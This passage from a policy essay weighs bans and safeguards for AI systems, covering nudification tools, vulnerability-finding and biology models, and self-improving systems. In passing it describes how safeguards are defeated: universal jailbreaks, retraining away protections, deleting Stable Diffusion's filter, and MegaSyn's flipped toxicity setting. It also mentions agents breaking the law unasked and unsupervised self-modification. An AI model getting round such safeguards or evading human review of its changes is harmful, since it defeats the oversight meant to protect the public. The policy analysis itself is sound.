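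A general image model passes both of the narrower tests because people mostly use it for harmless pictures. Whether it passes the no-adequate-safeguard test depends on its filters. The EU has not yet settled how good the filters must be and is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. A use restriction works somewhat better for a general model than for the undressing tool, because a company that hosts a mainstream model can look for abusive requests and close accounts.

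### Software flaws and biological weapons

A model that finds software flaws is hard to judge from its answers, because a security team and a criminal might both ask for the best way to break into a particular network, and the correct answer is the same. But a company that hosts the model can find out who is asking and whether they have permission, so restricting who can use it can separate the two fairly well.

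The restriction covers only one company's model, so someone whom that company turns away can try another. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested several developers' safeguards and found that some were robust while others failed quickly and cheaply.

The biology model passes the two narrower tests just as easily, because students and vaccine researchers would use it every day and most people would use it for something else. The safeguards differ, however. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of monitoring and controlling models while they run and found that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. These methods work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not highly skilled. Anyone who retrains a downloaded model can remove its built-in protections, though external controls, such as those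 of a hosting platform, can remain.

Wang and colleagues separate two dangers from such a model. It could help untrained people make a known pathogen, or it could help experts design one deadlier than any known. Controls on laboratories and materials do more to reduce the first danger, because amateurs usually have neither, while trained researchers may already have both. Not releasing the model for download matters more when it could help experts.

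Ansari cites Gomes, who concludes that restricting open-weight models without also governing the hardware they run on only displaces the risk. This is a strong objection to a ban if equally capable models are already available to download, but a weak one if the banned model would be the first of its kind.

### A system that improves itself

A company could run a self-improving system in a sealed laboratory to make it better at scheduling trains. This is lawful in most places, so the no-lawful-use test would not ban the system. It is unclear whether the normal-use test would, because the system is meant to run unsupervised and people disagree about whether that can be safe.

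Under the no-adequate-safeguard test, the obvious safeguard is human approval of each change. Suppose each change has a 1 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that the system's own checks miss. After 100 changes, the chance of at least one such fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If human reviewers caught nine in ten of these faults, the chance of at least one getting through would fall to about 10 percent. Real reviewers might do much worse, particularly if the system wrote changes faster than they could read them.

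As with the magnets, the verdict depends on how one defines the product. A "self-improving system" passes the test if requiring approval makes it safe enough, but a "system that improves itself without approval" fails because that requirement removes the feature that defines it.

An ordinary use restriction would miss the main danger here because there may be no user to punish, as with agents that break the law unasked. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats such behaviour as a separate danger from misuse. Lawmakers could instead forbid developers to run such a system without approving its changes. This rule would restrict how a company uses its own system, but in practice it would be hard to distinguish from a ban on systems with a listed trait, the approach some members of Congress prefer.

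### Adding harmless functions

Suppose the maker of the undressing tool adds a calendar. The tool now has an acceptable use, such as recording a dentist's appointment, so it clearly passes the no-lawful-use test even though it still undresses people as well as before. The test's main weakness is that almost any maker can pass it by quickly adding a harmless feature.

Adding a calendar is less likely to get a product past the normal-use test, since the calendar counts only if people would normally use it. If 98 percent of visitors upload photographs and nobody opens the calendar, a regulator can reasonably treat it as a pretence. But a regulator who accepts the maker's description of the product will be fooled. A maker could also get past the test without pretence, by building a good photo editor with a million ordinary customers and leaving the undressing function in.

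The calendar function makes no difference under the no-adequate-safeguard test. Its harmless use adds no risk in itself, but the calendar could increase the total risk by attracting customers who then discover the other function.

A developer might try to escape a ban on AI systems that have no lawful use by adding a harmless feature, such as a calendar. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't need to, because the model already has thousands of harmless uses. The Supreme Court faced a mild version of this problem when it asked whether a video recorder had substantial noninfringing uses. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) avoids the problem by banning systems based on inadequate safeguards as well as intended purpose. Adding a calendar might help a maker escape the ban based on intended purpose, but not the one based on inadequate safeguards.

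### Repairing the test

One solution is for regulators to judge a single capability, asking whether the undressing function has a realistic lawful use and ignoring the calendar. Minnesota's law works roughly like this. According to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, from 1 August 2026 the state banned apps and websites that let users make sexual images of people without consent, and companies could be fined $500,000. xAI, whose assistant Grok has many other uses, sued to stop the law.

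This repair works best if the maker can remove the capability and sell everything else. OpenAI, for example, removed violent and sexual pictures from the data it used to train its image model DALL-E 2. The repair works badly for the ability to find software flaws, because defenders need the same skill as attackers. Even the ability to digitally undress people in pictures is not unlawful in itself, since nobody can tell from the model whether the person consented. A regulator would still have to ask how people normally use the capability, so this repair improves the normal-use test more than the no-lawful-use test.

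Another fix is to judge the product in its least safe configuration. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in MegaSyn, a drug discovery program, so that it rewarded toxic molecules instead of penalising them. After a few hours on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000, some of which it predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. A regulator who examined only the normal setting would have seen a useful medical tool. Users could also switch off the safety filter in early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

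This repair is too harsh for a hosted product, because outsiders cannot choose the setting. For a published one, it raises the question of whether developers should be held responsible for what strangers do. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decision-making, warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could go too far, especially for open-source AI. It argued that suppliers who take proper precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. Shultz and colleagues want the EU's ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models as well. AlgorithmWatch's argument is stronger when a small developer's model is no more dangerous than others already available. For the biology model, the developer's good intentions matter less than what a stranger could do with the file.

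The remaining option is to judge the system together with its safeguards, as the frontier developers do. This suits hosted models, but the judgment is only as reliable as the evidence about the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes a lack of evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses, and wide differences in how much developers disclose.

A sensible compromise is to judge a system by the least safe configuration a stranger could realistically reach. For a downloaded model, that is a copy without its safeguards, and for a hosted model, it is the system after the best known jailbreak. For each model it tested, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. A regulator could use such estimates to assess how well a hosted model is protected, although the cost may fall as attackers improve.

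### The trade-off between misuse and good use

A safeguard usually hinders some good uses along with the bad ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff* in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. They describe a filter on DALL-E 2 that refused to draw "Joe Biden announcing his campaign, wearing a funny hat", but a user who wanted a violent picture could still ask for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, so their argument covers the first four systems in the table but not a system that causes harm by itself.

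Anderljung and Hazell divide harmful use into stages. Someone obtains a capability, uses it and harms somebody, and then other people respond. For a fake intimate picture, society could limit the tool, remove the picture from websites or prosecute the person who made it. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act at the later stages, because people know more by then. A website's operator can see whom a picture shows and who posted it, while the tool's developer sees only a request.

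In "Protecting Society from AI Misuse", Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell argue that governments or developers should restrict an AI capability itself if later measures would not work well enough, the harm is large, and a targeted restriction is available. Their clearest example is DeepNude, an app that removed clothing from people in pictures. Because such an app does more harm than good, they would welcome a restriction that made it worthless. For drug discovery programs such as MegaSyn, they suggest giving users access through the owner's computers, with a filter on highly toxic molecules and an approval process for researchers who need them.

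They also offer a way to compare restrictions with two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of good use. The *targetedness ratio* is the share of misuse harm that a restriction prevents divided by the share of good use it destroys. (Their prose turns this one upside down, but their equation has it the right way round.) Let B be the value of good use, H the harm from misuse, q the share of harm prevented and l the share of good use lost. Multiplying the two ratios gives

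(H / B) × (q / l) = qH / lB.

If the result is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys, so it is better than doing nothing.

In later work, Wang and colleagues start by preferring rules on conduct but accept direct rules on the technology under conditions much like those of Anderljung and Hazell, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ansari's later findings imply that access through a company's computers offers limited protection, because a state or company that wants to misuse its own model can turn the controls off.

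*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) adds another trade-off. Some work on alignment may increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a terrorist. The paper suggests that work on robustness, which makes a model harder to trick, could reduce the risks of both misalignment and misuse. If the paper is right, a regulator should not treat a model's obedience to its users as evidence that it is safe to publish.

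### An example in invented units

Suppose a hosted model's good uses are worth 100 units a year, and without safeguards its misuse would cost 500. If the company releases it, the net value is

100(1 − l) − 500(1 − q).

A ban that everyone obeys has a net value of zero, since it removes both the good and the bad.

| Choice | Good use kept | Misuse remaining | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 100 | 500 | −400 |
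| Safeguards that stop 75% of misuse | 100 | 125 | −25 |
| Safeguards that stop 90% of misuse | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Safeguards that stop 90% of misuse and lose 30% of good use | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Safeguards that stop three quarters of the misuse are worse than a ban here. They must stop 80 percent to break even, because the remaining 20 percent does 100 units of harm, which equals the value of the good use. If the safeguards also block 30 percent of the good use, its value falls to 70 units and the break-even point rises to 86 percent.

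Preventing one percentage point of misuse is worth 5 units, and one percentage point of good use is worth 1, so tightening a safeguard makes sense as long as it loses fewer than five points of good use for each additional point of misuse it stops. A filter may therefore be justified even if developers are right that it annoys many honest customers.

The example also shows a limit of the two ratios. The 75 percent safeguards block no good use, so l is zero and their targetedness ratio is infinite. Releasing the model with them is far better than releasing it with no safeguards, but a ban is better still. The ratio shows whether a safeguard is worth having, but deciding whether to release the model with that safeguard requires the net value.

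### What the sum leaves out

**Uncertainty.** Nobody knows q in advance. Suppose experts think the safeguards are equally likely to stop 95 percent of misuse or only 65 percent. The net value of release would be 75 in the first case and −75 in the second, an average of zero, so releasing the model looks no better or worse than banning it. But a company that hosts the model could monitor it for a month and withdraw it if the safeguards were failing. It would lose about 6 units in the bad case and gain 75 in the good one, an average gain of about 34. A developer that publishes the parameters cannot withdraw them, so its average would still be zero. Uncertainty is therefore a reason for a limited, reversible release, but only if the company can detect failures quickly.

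**Irreversible harm.** Thousands of small frauds and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing 500,000 could both have an expected cost of 500. That figure doesn't reflect that a court can compensate fraud victims but can't undo a pandemic. Many people would pay extra to avoid the small chance of disaster, and it seems reasonable for a regulator to do so on their behalf.

**Who bears the harm.** Good uses of a general-purpose model benefit its developer and customers, while misuse often hurts people who never used it. Shultz and colleagues searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known to host sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The link was often indirect, such as a page showing a member's portrait beside an undressing tool.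 The researchers found manipulated pictures accessible online for eight members, all women. Even if a model's total benefits exceed its harms, these women are not compensated unless somebody pays them, and money would be a poor remedy.

**Rivals.** Suppose another company offers an equally useful model with no safeguards, and 80 percent of the people the first company turns away go there. The first company's choice then affects only the other 20 percent of both good and bad users. Releasing the model with 90 percent safeguards would be better than a ban by 10 units instead of 50, and a ban would be better than releasing it with 75 percent safeguards by 5 units instead of 25. Rivals therefore make any one company's decision less important and a rule that covers every company more important, but they don't make an unsafe release a good idea.

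### Wrongly banning and wrongly allowing

A regulator who is unsure can make two mistakes. She can ban a model that would have done more good than harm, or allow one that does more harm than good. Let G be the yearly gain from allowing a safe model, L the yearly loss from allowing a dangerous one, and p the chance that it is dangerous. Allowing the model is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, so a ban is better if

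p > G / (G + L).

In the example, the model is worth 50 units if the 90 percent safeguards work and −400 if they fail completely. A ban is better if the chance of complete failure is above 50/450, or about 11 percent, so the regulator could be fairly confident that the safeguards work and still be right to ban the model. If failure would mean a loss of 50,000 units, a 0.1 percent chance of it would be enough to justify a ban.

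This reasoning could justify banning any model, even a harmless one, because anyone can imagine a disaster so large that a tiny chance of it seems to warrant a ban. Wang and colleagues offer a useful check by requiring that a harm be plausible and attributable to the technology. A regulator should need some evidence for the probability p, as well as a large loss L.

The harm from a wrong ban is also easy to underestimate because the people it hurts seldom know it. A patient can't tell that a banned model would have found a treatment for her. Anderljung and Hazell write that limiting access to the best models can keep academics from studying their risks, so a wrong ban may make later decisions worse. The harm continues until someone lifts the ban, and the long disputes over magnets and shock devices suggest that regulators may be slow to correct their mistakes.

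American judges make roughly this comparison when deciding whether to suspend a law during a lawsuit. If they suspend Minnesota's law and it turns out to be valid, people will have suffered in the meantime from pictures it would have prevented. If they leave it in force and it turns out to be unconstitutional, xAI and its users will have lost lawful speech. xAI says the law violates the right to free speech, and the state says it is narrowly drawn, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026).

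In September the trial judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on image "nudification", finding "without hesitation" that the balance strongly favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). A month later a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

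A ban is easy to justify for a tool built only to undress people in images, because a mistaken ban would deprive a few consenting adults of an amusement. It is harder to justify for a general image model, because many honest users would lose something they value. That is a good reason to require better filters before considering a ban.

Mistakenly banning a model that finds software flaws could increase the harm the ban was meant to prevent. Defenders would lose a tool for repairing their systems, while attackers might keep using a rival's model or one they had already downloaded. A regulator should therefore ban such a model only if she has good evidence that its safeguards are failing.

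Waiting does much less harm in the case of the open-weight biology model. The developer can host it with safeguards in the meantime and publish it next year if the danger turns out to be small. If the developer publishes it now and the danger turns out to be large, nobody can reverse the decision. Some researchers would be unable to modify the model during the wait, but that is a modest loss compared with a serious chance of an engineered epidemic.

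Much the same is true of requiring human approval for a self-improving system. An unnecessary requirement would slow the developer down, perhaps a great deal if its rivals ignored the rule, but a government could later relax it. If the requirement was necessary and nobody imposed it, the system might change in ways people no longer understood, and adding the approval step afterwards could be difficult or impossible.
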